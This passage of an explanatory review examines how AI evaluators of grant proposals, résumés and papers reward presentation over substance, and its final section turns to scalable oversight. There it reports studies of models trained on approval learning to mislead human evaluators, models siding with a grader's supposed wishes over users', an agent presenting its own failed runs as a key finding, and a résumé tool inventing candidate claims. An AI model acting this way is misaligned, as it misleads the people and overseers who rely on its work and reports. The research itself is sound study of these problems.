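This is a response to a stated fact rather than to emotional language, but it still gives applicants a reason to shape their stories. A model usually can't check whether someone lost a job because sales fell or because they kept missing shifts. An applicant who leaves out the missed shifts could gain more than one who writes movingly about losing a job when sales fell.

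Some selectors ask applicants about hardship. The rubric that Aggarwal and colleagues used at Purdue includes whether applicants reflect on personal, academic or research challenges and show how they adapted. An evaluator that gives credit for such a story is following its instructions, so comparing applicants who mention hardship with those who don't can't show whether emotion influenced the score. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) tests how models use socioeconomic information in college admissions, but it presents that information as a list of attributes, so it can't show whether the way an applicant tells a hardship story affects the result.

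A direct test would compare a plain and a moving account of the same hardship, with every date, event and achievement unchanged. Until someone runs this test on real applications, the effect of emotional appeals on AI evaluators' scores will remain mostly unknown. The evidence from mathematics and mock trials gives little reason to assume that a sad story reliably raises a score.

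## How human evaluators respond to polish

An organisation that drops its AI evaluator has to give the work back to people, who also favour polished writing. This bias therefore counts against AI evaluators only if it is larger than the human one, more uniform across evaluators, or easier for applicants to exploit. The evidence on whether it is larger is mixed, but there is a stronger case that it is more uniform and easier to exploit.

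### Experiments with edited papers and résumés

*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) tested something close to a content-preserving rewrite with human judges. It used 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, reorganising introductions, simplifying sentences and cutting needless hedges. The students checked that the edits had not changed the meaning. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and none saw both versions of the same paper.

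The economists scored the edited versions 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Differences between authors can't explain this, because the same papers appear in both groups. The editing may have helped partly by making the facts easier to find. The editors made sure each abstract stated the question, the method and the main findings, and the median economist took only four and a half minutes to evaluate a paper.

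An effect of 0.4 points is at least as large as most of the effects Li and colleagues found in AI reviewers, though the comparison is loose because student drafts have more room for improvement than conference submissions. Feld and colleagues also cite a 1980 experiment in which experts rated four management papers lower when they were better written.

The largest experiment on writing help took place in an online labour market in 2021, before ChatGPT. In van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, a random half of 480,948 new job seekers got a tool that flagged errors in their profiles and suggested changes to style and tone. Among job seekers whose profiles the platform approved, 3.1 per cent of those without the tool found work within a month. The tool raised that share by about a quarter of a percentage point, a relative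 increase of 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13). Job seekers with the tool did not apply for more jobs or ask for different pay.

Because applicants were assigned to the two groups at random, the difference can't be explained by one group having better applicants. Random assignment doesn't show whether employers were right to respond to better writing. On what van Inwegen and colleagues call the clarity view, good writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. On the signalling view, employers treat good writing as a sign of ability, so they should be disappointed by workers whose writing was improved by a tool. Employers rated workers from the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10, which the researchers take as support for the clarity view.

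That support is weaker than it looks because the extra hires made up only about 7 per cent of all hires among people with the tool. If employers had rated every extra hire a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07 points, which is within the 0.10 margin of error. The researchers calculate that they would probably have noticed if the extra hires were even slightly worse, but this is hard to reconcile with their published figures.

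The tool also changed the writing very little on average. It raised the share of correctly spelled words from 96.4 to 96.5 per cent, with most of the gain among the weakest spellers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to word-level polish, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to confident framing or emotional appeal.

### Promotional and AI-assisted grant proposals

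Studies of grant funding involve larger stakes but have weaker designs. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 16,730 proposals. Most had gone to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, and the rest to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF). At the Danish foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11 per cent for the least promotional proposals to 21 per cent for the most promotional. By the paper's estimate of the slope, that increase corresponds to going from almost no promotional words to about one word in every 47, roughly twice the median.

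Peng and colleagues adjusted for each applicant's publications, citations and grant history but could not adjust for the quality of the idea, so their study can't separate the effect of the writing from that of a better application. More promotional proposals also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work and, when funded, led to papers in journals with higher impact factors. Promotional words may therefore be more common in proposals for better projects, though journal editors could be responding to the same promotional language. Some words on the list, such as "international", "multidisciplinary" and "largest", can also be factual descriptions of a project.

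A second part of the study replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms. A language model trained to detect sentiment usually rated the altered proposals as less positive, but no grant reviewer read them. Some replacements also changed the claim, as when a "revolutionary" innovation became a "different" one.

Qian, Wen and colleagues at Northwestern University (2026) studied AI writing directly in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained about 5,700 confidential NIH and NSF submissions, including rejected ones, from two American universities and added 131,000 public awards. To measure AI involvement, they had GPT-3.5 reduce 2021 abstracts to bullet points and expand them again, then recorded how word frequencies changed. For each later abstract, they estimated the share of AI-modified sentences that would best account for its words. Estimates for 2023 to 2025 clustered near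 zero and around 10 to 15 per cent.

Abstracts with more AI involvement were closer in meaning to work the same agency had funded the year before. Among NSF awards, abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI involvement ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th. Among NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points. Rewording alone probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-3.5's versions of the 2021 abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals. But the relationship was not statistically significant when the researchers used Gemini instead of GPT-3.5 to build the measure.

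At the NIH, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. The researchers found no significant association at the NSF, but they had only 1,600 submissions there, compared with 4,100 for the NIH, and could have missed a similar association. The Northwestern Innovation Institute suggests that the NIH favours incremental, executable projects and that AI helps applicants fit that template. The paper calls such explanations speculative.

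Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals with that investigator's other proposals, which controls for lasting differences between applicants but not for differences between projects. A researcher might use AI more on a safe proposal than on a risky one, and the NIH might have preferred the safe one anyway. The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore claims more than the study can support. Clearer prose is also unlikely to explain the NIH result, because abstracts with more AI involvement were harder to read.

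### The same texts, judged by people and by models

None of these studies had a model evaluate the same texts. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, people and five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model.

| Item described | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
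| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

(Percentage of choices in favour of the AI-written description, from Laurito and colleagues.)

People also tended to choose GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so the models' preference for them exceeded people's by only 17 percentage points for papers and 12 for films. For products, people and models had opposite preferences, and the gap was 53 points.

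The product result is the most relevant because the two versions contained roughly the same facts. GPT-4 extracted the features from each human description, and the writing model worked from that list. For papers, the model wrote a new abstract from the full text, and for films it had only the title and year. But the human evidence is limited. Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

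A much smaller comparison of grammar corrections, in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), points the other way. When one correction rewrote a sentence and another only repaired it, people preferred the rewrite in 83.3 per cent of pairs and models in 66.7 per cent. Those percentages seem to come from 12 pairs, so the difference is two choices. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters also tended to find AI-improved scientific texts clearer and more exciting, but they disagreed about which versions were more trustworthy.

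Evidence from real selection decisions is indirect. Admissions officers marked down essays they suspected AI had written, and features of the writing predicted machine marks for coursework better than they predicted human marks. Together with the product descriptions, this suggests that models often favor machine-like polish more than people do. It doesn't establish that models respond more to good writing in general, and the economists' response to edited papers is a good reason to doubt that they do.

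### Why the same average bias can do more harm in a model

Even if people and models were equally biased on average, the consequences would differ because people's tastes vary more. British grant reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.24, so one reviewer could easily dislike a style that another enjoys.

Models seem to have very similar tastes. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the choices from the *AI–AI bias* experiment and found that each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points more than their general preferences predicted, with a 95 per cent interval from -0.8 to 4.6. The résumé research on self-preference did not make this comparison. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe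 brands, but the underlying data are public. Pagan and colleagues tested newer models and found that their nine evaluators often unanimously rewarded or penalised the same stylistic cues.

When evaluators share a taste, adding more of them doesn't cancel it out. If 100 applicants vary as much in presentation as in substance, a single evaluator's winner averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in substance. Averaging the scores of four evaluators with unrelated tastes raises that figure to 2.24, but averaging four runs of the same model leaves it at 1.77 because every run has the same taste. Human panels fall somewhere in between because people share some tastes.

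*Algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system, can also concentrate errors on the same people across organisations. Suppose that plain writing gives a strong applicant a one-in-five chance of wrongful rejection at each of three employers. If the employers' errors are independent, all three reject the applicant 0.8 per cent of the time. If they use the same model in the same way, the figure is 20 per cent. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they all fall on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) makes this point about hiring, arguing that differences between companies and their managers help different résumés get through in different places.

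Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if each employer had chosen independently at random.

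Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so agreement is not always a mistake. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found both correct and mistaken agreement among ten open models. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, and made the models less likely to choose older applicants. Neither study varied presentation, so although they show that models share errors in general, they don't test whether models share a taste in style.

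Monoculture can also benefit some applicants. In a second simulation, Kim and colleagues gave each employer one vacancy, so employers had to compete for applicants. When they all used the same model rather than different ones, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. Sending out many applications also gave less of an advantage. Employers did worse, because the applicants people had rated highest were less likely to be hired.

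An applicant can also write 20 versions of a proposal and have a model score them all before the deadline, which they can't do with a panel. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best version will score about 0.56 points above the average. The gain is useful only to the extent that the funder's evaluator would reproduce it, but because models share tastes, the applicant doesn't need to know which one the funder uses. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, optimised presentation raised papers' scores by 1.21 points, about three times what six hours of professional editing gained from the economists. The papers and methods differed, so the ratio is only suggestive.

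### Measuring and correcting the bias

The same repeatability makes a model much easier to test. A person who has read one version of a paper can't judge the other independently, which is why no economist in *Writing Matters* saw both. A model can score each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other. Feld and colleagues emailed 167 economists to recruit 30, and collected 300 judgments. Bone and colleagues collected 121,600 decisions from each model, and their final run took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A funder could measure how its own model responds to bolder claims before a competition opens, which it can't do with a human panel that hasn't met yet.

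Correcting the bias is harder than measuring it. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting competing answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so at least half of it remained. Chen and Xiao found that presenting résumés in the chat format the models were trained on helped several of them identify stronger candidates, but their decisions still changed with the presentation. A correction that works for one model may fail when the supplier replaces that model, so the organisation would have to repeat the test after each update. The advantage over a human panel exists only if somebody runs the test. Kim and colleagues point out that New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but that studies of what happens when several employers share one are still rare.

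## Why scores follow presentation, and which review designs help

In the rewriting experiment by Li and colleagues, reframing a paper's claims and evidence changed AI reviewers' scores, but changing its vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference. A simple preference for good prose would not explain this result. Researchers have suggested several more specific causes, which point to different remedies.

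### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the probabilities a language model assigns to its words. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI judges favour text with low perplexity, which includes most of their own output. That year, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more.

Newer tests have weakened both accounts. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that the judge had answered badly. They compared how often it chose its own bad answer over a better one with how often it chose another model's equally bad answer. A judge that can't do the task may choose almost at random, which looks like self-preference without this comparison. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average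 of 89.6 per cent of the measured effect. The remaining self-preference may not disappear as models grow. On one set of open-ended questions, it was 5 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 12 points for one with 32 billion.

Perplexity doesn't fully explain the remaining self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison limited to the texts each judge found most probable. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 on a programming test, though only 1.03 on a medical one. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when it was correctly labeled and 4.60 when the label credited someone else. The text was identical, so familiarity can't explain the difference.

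Two results from the rewritten papers also count against familiarity as an explanation. If familiarity raised scores, replacing an author's wording with a model's should help whatever the new wording is like, but the vocabulary rewrites gained almost nothing in either direction. A reviewer should also favour rewrites by the same model, but under the standard instructions GPT-5.5 raised its scores by an average of 0.05 points for its own rewrites and 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.8's. Many of the original papers may already have contained model-written prose, which would hide some of the effect. Familiarity is still a plausible reason why different models prefer AI-written résumé summaries and product descriptions, but it explains the effect of framing poorly.

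### Training on human preferences

Developers train AI assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, often using a reward model, which learns to predict those choices. If people choose confident, tidy or long answers slightly more often, the trained assistant may learn to treat these features as signs of quality.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the answer full of jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other was not. The researchers then created pairs that differed mainly in one exaggerated feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated answer (a correlation of -0.12), while a reward model tended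 to favour it (+0.36).

Other evidence suggests that models exaggerate weak human tendencies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have limited influence on human choices. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content in 73 to 97 per cent of pairs. Two people chose the formatted text 57 per cent of the time on average, although they judged only 30 pairs.

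If preference training makes models sensitive to presentation, a base model, which hasn't had that training, should be less sensitive than the assistant built from it. Bone and colleagues' résumé experiment used both kinds of model but can't test this, because it didn't vary presentation.

The explanation only partly fits the results for the rewritten papers. It could account for the higher scores when papers emphasised their results. But reward models also gave higher scores to jargon, whereas a more formal technical style raised papers' scores only a little, perhaps because the papers were already technical. If evaluators had learned to prefer assured answers, confident papers should also have scored higher, but the main effect was that hedging lowered scores.

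Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. Their disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, a fairly small improvement.

### Reading without a way to check

An evaluator that can't verify a claim might use the writer's confidence as a hint about whether it is true. If so, presentation should matter less when the evaluator has better evidence. Pagan and colleagues' cover-letter results fit this prediction, since the choice of writer mattered much less when evaluators also saw the CV. But adding any second document would probably dilute the letter's influence.

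In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with 600 research ideas. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or overconfident language. Others removed the supporting detail, added a logical flaw or made the idea stronger. Models scored the versions with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with the titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to the idea.

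| | No literature | Papers from the field | Papers relevant to the idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score difference between a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Stronger idea scored higher | 54% | 53% | 44% |
| Stronger idea in plain style scored above a weaker one in persuasive style | 58% | 55% | 53% |

(Averages for four general-purpose models, calculated from Ji and colleagues. A tie counts as a failure in the last two rows.)

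Giving the models relevant papers more than halved the effect of style, but it also made them worse at recognising the stronger idea. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the style difference fell from 0.49 to 0.20, while its success at recognising stronger ideas fell from 76 to 40 per cent. The smaller style effect therefore only partly supports the prediction, since some of it came from the models giving everything similar scores. The papers were also limited as evidence, because an abstract can help a model judge whether an idea is new, but usually not whether its reasoning has a flaw.

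The last row comes close to directly testing presentation against substance. The models were no less accurate there, where the weaker idea was packaged persuasively, than in the row above. The comparison is rough because the two rows use different pairs, but it suggests that these models' main problem was that they struggled to recognise substance at all.

### Gaps that go unnoticed

An applicant can leave out a weak point instead of describing it well. An AI evaluator might then guess the missing information or not notice that it is missing. These two failures are easy to confuse, but only guessing seems to have a simple remedy.

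*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a test in which two models answered questions that the supplied material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90 per cent. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0 and 6 per cent.

Instructions do much less to help a model notice missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took AI-written notes of medical consultations, removed a fact from some and added or altered one in others. They then gave each note to AI judges along with the transcript. Eight versions of the judge scored the altered note below the correct one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with a missing fact, the figure was 50 to 63 per cent, where 50 is chance. Rewording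 the instructions, taking repeated votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector of missing facts.

Models may miss omissions because their attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to one another, has nothing to process where a passage is missing. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models found omissions much more easily when a placeholder marked the spot, which supports this explanation. People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which doctors caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each.

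This helps explain why AI reviewers overlooked missing team members in grant proposals, but it can't explain why a paper with all its results intact scores higher when the writing emphasizes them more.

### Repeating the author's assessment

A paper contains results and its authors' opinion of them. If an AI reviewer largely repeats that opinion, the paper's framing will affect its score but its vocabulary won't.

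Older models did seem to review papers in this way. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI reviews of 1,683 papers, using the number of scientific terms as a rough measure of detail. In reviews for one conference, people's comments on weaknesses contained 50 per cent more terms for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained only 5.7 per cent more. GPT-4o wrote in detail about strengths whatever the quality of the paper. A reviewer that mostly restated the authors' case would produce this pattern.

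In a newer experiment on confident and hedged papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted the positive and negative points in each review. Confident versions received more favourable comments on method, theory and contribution, and the share of positive comments correlated at 0.81 with the overall score. The models also praised the presentation more, but this was almost unrelated to the change in score. So they gave a more favourable account of the same research rather than openly rewarding better writing.

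Of the proposed causes, the one that best fits the pattern is that reviewers repeat authors' opinions of their own work. Authors express those opinions when they describe novelty, evidence and scope, which had the largest effects. This cause also explains the penalty for hedging, because reviewers will repeat the authors' doubts too. However, signposting made little difference, which counts against this explanation because clearly signposted contributions should be easy to repeat.

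A better test would delete the authors' opinions and leave the methods and results. If repeating those opinions is the main cause, the confident and hedged versions should score about the same. Neither rewriting experiment included such a version, so this explanation is an inference. The other causes may also contribute, particularly the lack of ways to check, since an evaluator has more reason to repeat an opinion it can't test.

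### Scoring criteria separately

The simplest change is to have the evaluator score each criterion separately. This can direct its attention to parts of a submission it would otherwise skip, as section-by-section grant review did. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that writing out the criteria first also makes a model's preferences more consistent.

Evaluators that score each criterion separately still read the same prose, and confident wording raised their marks for both soundness and evidence. Stricter instructions lowered scores but didn't make reviewers less sensitive to framing. Rubrics don't prevent self-preference either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges of medical answers favoured their own with a rubric, and seven did without one. Hiding who wrote the answers made very little difference.

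Ji and colleagues trained a small model to separate style from substance before scoring. It identified the style of each idea and flagged what the judge should disregard. The share of pairs in which the stronger idea scored higher rose from 50 to 76 per cent, and from 55 to 90 per cent when the weaker idea had the more persuasive style. The effect of style alone fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50. Simply asking the judge to consider style barely helped.

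These gains are large, but the small model was trained on the same kinds of rewriting that appeared in the test, and real applicants would write in ways its training didn't cover. If its labels also covered the hollow and flawed versions, the judge could have used them to identify the weaker idea.

### Extracting claims and checking them

A more thorough design lists the claims, checks each one, and bases the score on the results. Fox and colleagues tested this on medical notes, using a program that listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each appeared in the note. They also tested a single prompt that told a model to do both steps.

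| | Flagged notes with a missing fact | Flagged complete notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate extraction and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both steps in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

(From Fox and colleagues.)

About a third of the improvement came from having a list, and the rest came from requiring a definite answer for each fact. Both methods still missed most of the gaps, especially when the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt had a larger reasoning budget than the ordinary judge, so comparing the two isn't quite fair.

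A medical note can be checked for omissions against the transcript, which shows what the note should contain. Applications have no equivalent record, and a list extracted from one includes only what the applicant chose to mention. To find omissions, the evaluator needs a second list of what the application should contain, taken from the funding call or job description.

Suppose a funder asks applicants for their results, partner schools, staffing plans and child-protection policy. A charity applies for money to expand its reading programme from two schools to six. It writes: "Our proven programme transforms young readers. Forty pupils joined and 31 finished. Four more schools are eager to take part, and a full-time coordinator will lead the work."

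1. Before reading the application, the model turns the call into a list of requirements.
2. It extracts each claim from the application, with the exact words and their location.
3. It compares every claim and requirement with the attached documents.
4. A separate model scores the completed table without seeing the original prose.

| Requirement | Claim | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
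| Results | 31 of 40 pupils finished | Attendance register | Supported |
| Results | The programme improves reading | No reading scores | Unsupported |
| Partner schools | Four more schools want to join | Letters from two | Partly supported |
| Staffing | Full-time coordinator | Budget covers two days a week | Contradicted |
| Child protection | None | No policy attached | Missing |

Submitting two more letters would change the table, but replacing "eager" with "honoured" would not. The table also separates the finding that pupils stayed from the claim that they learned to read better, a distinction that the word "proven" obscures.

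Presentation could still affect the extraction step, since the model might miss a claim in a footnote or accept a vague one as specific. There seems to be no published test of the whole design on real applications. A useful test would compare the design's flip rate and detection of planted flaws with those of an evaluator that reads the full text.

The attachments also come from the charity, so a careful funder would want to check some claims against other sources. A model with the right tools could look up a charity's registration, find a cited paper or rerun an analysis. But none of the selection experiments measures how much such checks would reduce the effect of presentation. Ji and colleagues' literature searches come closest, and their results were mixed.

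### When the AI system adds the claims

Any step that rewrites or summarises an application can also introduce errors. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Hiroko Takano tested a system that improves résumés, then uses them to generate interview questions and feedback. The experiment used ten invented candidates, each with two job descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the process 60 times under each of three conditions: no safeguard, written rules against unsupported claims, and a human check after each of the first two stages.

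| | No safeguard | Written rules | Human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Résumés with an unsupported claim | 97% | 50% | 75% |
| Unsupported claims per résumé | 6.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Match with the job description (1 to 5) | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

The last row shows how an evaluator could reward these inventions. An AI judge scored how well the résumés matched the job, separately from their accuracy, and gave the highest marks to the condition with the most unsupported claims. Each job description also contained a requirement that the candidate did not meet. The résumés falsely implied that the candidate met it in 47 per cent of cases before the human check, 2 per cent after it, and 5 per cent with written rules.

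The human reviewer removed every invented name and contact detail. But even with a list of each candidate's real claims, the reviewer corrected only about 55 per cent of the plausible new claims and missing qualifiers, such as "basic" before a skill. Takano did not test written rules and a human check together, though the two caught somewhat different errors.

Candidates with experience in two fields had more unsupported claims than specialists (7.9 versus 6.1), and the model tended to blend their two fields. This suggests that career changers face more risk, but only four résumés combined two fields.

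Takano was the only human reviewer, and all the candidates were fictitious, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. In a smaller run of the first stage, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, still added unsupported claims to 90 per cent of résumés. The system's job was also to make résumés more attractive, not to evaluate them. Even so, a claim-extraction system should keep the applicant's exact words beside each claim so that a person can spot additions.

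The experiment also gives some evidence that AI can check claims against a reference. Takano gave a Gemini model the original résumé and lists of what it did and did not contain. The model correctly classified 18 of 20 sampled outputs by whether they contained any unsupported claims. However, this tests agreement with the original résumé, which in real hiring might itself be false.

### Questioning the applicant

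An interviewer can ask about what a document leaves out. Gecker reports that the California Institute of Technology has introduced an AI interview for applicants who submit research projects. Students upload their research, a chatbot questions them about it on video, and faculty review the recording. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, describes the interview as a gauge of authenticity.

Questioning applicants could reveal whether they understand work that a consultant or chatbot may have helped produce. A student who ran an experiment should be able to explain why they discarded a measurement, even if that detail isn't in the paper. But understanding a project doesn't prove that the student did it, and a well-coached applicant could prepare for likely questions.

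Interviews also bring back the problem of presentation. Pallie wants to see whether students show joy and passion for their projects, which may favour outgoing applicants. AI evaluators gave lower scores to hedged interview answers in simulations, but faculty assess the recordings at Caltech. Gecker's report includes no accuracy figures. A good trial would include students who had done the work and others who had only studied someone else's, and measure how often faculty could tell them apart with and without the interview.

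### The costs of favouring what can be checked

Applicants can learn to supply checkable claims, just as they learned to write confident prose. If an evaluator counts supported claims, the reading charity could raise its score by collecting letters that commit the schools to nothing, or by splitting one result into five claims.

Research on training language models offers a parallel. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalized length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another, so developers also need to examine the answers the model gives after training. By analogy, a funder that tests its evaluator only on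 last year's applications won't find out how applicants respond to the new rules.

Strict checking can also penalise sound judgment about things that nobody has documented. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes a case where human reviewers suspected that test data had leaked into a model's training. The concern was reasonable, but the available papers could not confirm it. Early research ideas have the same problem because their most important claims are often predictions. Trattner and LaRosa pointed out that a project in a well-studied area usually has more that can be verified than one in a neglected area.

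Some applicants have fewer records. A group of volunteers might have taught the same 40 pupils without keeping a register, and someone who spent years caring for a relative may have no employer to confirm what they learned. Marking their claims as false would be a mistake, because a missing document doesn't contradict them. The funder could ask for other evidence, such as a call with the head teacher, before scoring the application. That would be fairer, but it would take staff time, and a friendly head teacher might exaggerate.

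## AI models as judges of other models' arguments

Companies that use AI models for research also run short of people to check the work. A model can draft a thousand research proposals overnight, but an experienced researcher needs several minutes to read one. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI work that people can't fully check, often with help from other AI models. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* treats it as the problem of keeping AI systems aligned (doing what people intend) when direct evaluation is impossible or impractical. An obvious method is to have a second model judge the first one's work.

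The judge will often face an argument that it can't verify:

- A research proposal predicts that an experiment will be worth running, and the only sure test is to run it.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Test results can support it, but someone has to judge whether the tests cover the dangers that matter.
- An explanation of conduct is a model's own account of what it did and why.

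Explanations can mislead without any intent to deceive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that read only the write-up would see an interesting result and miss the mistake, which is visible in the logs.

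### The inference from selection to oversight

The results from grants, hiring and peer review suggest a worry about this arrangement, which rests on three premises:

1. Judges' scores change with presentation even when the substance stays the same.
2. The model under judgment controls the presentation, and its developers may train it on the judge's scores.
3. Checking the substance costs far more than reading about it.

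If all three hold, training could make models' arguments more convincing faster than it makes them more correct, and the scores would keep rising. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that nothing else exposes the errors before the judge decides. An opposing model or a mechanical check might expose them.

The rewritten papers support the first premise, but mainly for how authors frame their claims and evidence. Some models responded several times as strongly as others, so a developer could measure this weakness and choose a judge with less of it.

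Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared judges trained to have different characters and found that they scored identical stories differently. The judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Earlier research found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Garg points out that the best judge of a model's conduct may therefore be a closely related model, which may also share its blind spots.

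### What training on a judge's scores does

A model can learn to write what a judge scores highly without being told that the judge exists. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so if a judge gives higher scores to proposals that stress their own importance, the model will write more of them. This is the same process as picking the highest-scoring of 100 applicants, except that developers repeat it many times and each round starts from the results of the last.

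In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval, then had people evaluate their answers under time pressure. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 per cent on reading questions and 18 per cent on programming problems.

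A model might also form a belief about what its grader wants and act on it. This is harder to detect, because a model that writes good code to please a grader looks the same as one that writes good code to help its user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two by training models on invented documents stating that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. After this training, a model that seeks reward should do what the grader wants, while one that cares about its users should do what they want.

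Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well. Later versions sided more with the grader. This supports the second premise by suggesting that such training can teach a model to follow its grader's supposed preferences when they conflict with other people's. But the run included no safety training, and the experiment tested which instructions the models followed, not how persuasively they wrote. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval will write persuasively only if it predicts that this will work better than giving a correct answer.

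Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, reports a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He considers it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is an opinion based on use, and it doesn't separate better presentation from other ways of getting a high rating.

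### How much checking costs

Testing an idea can cost much more than reading about it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, whose summary is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. A judge could have read their proposals in minutes without learning how small the gains would be.

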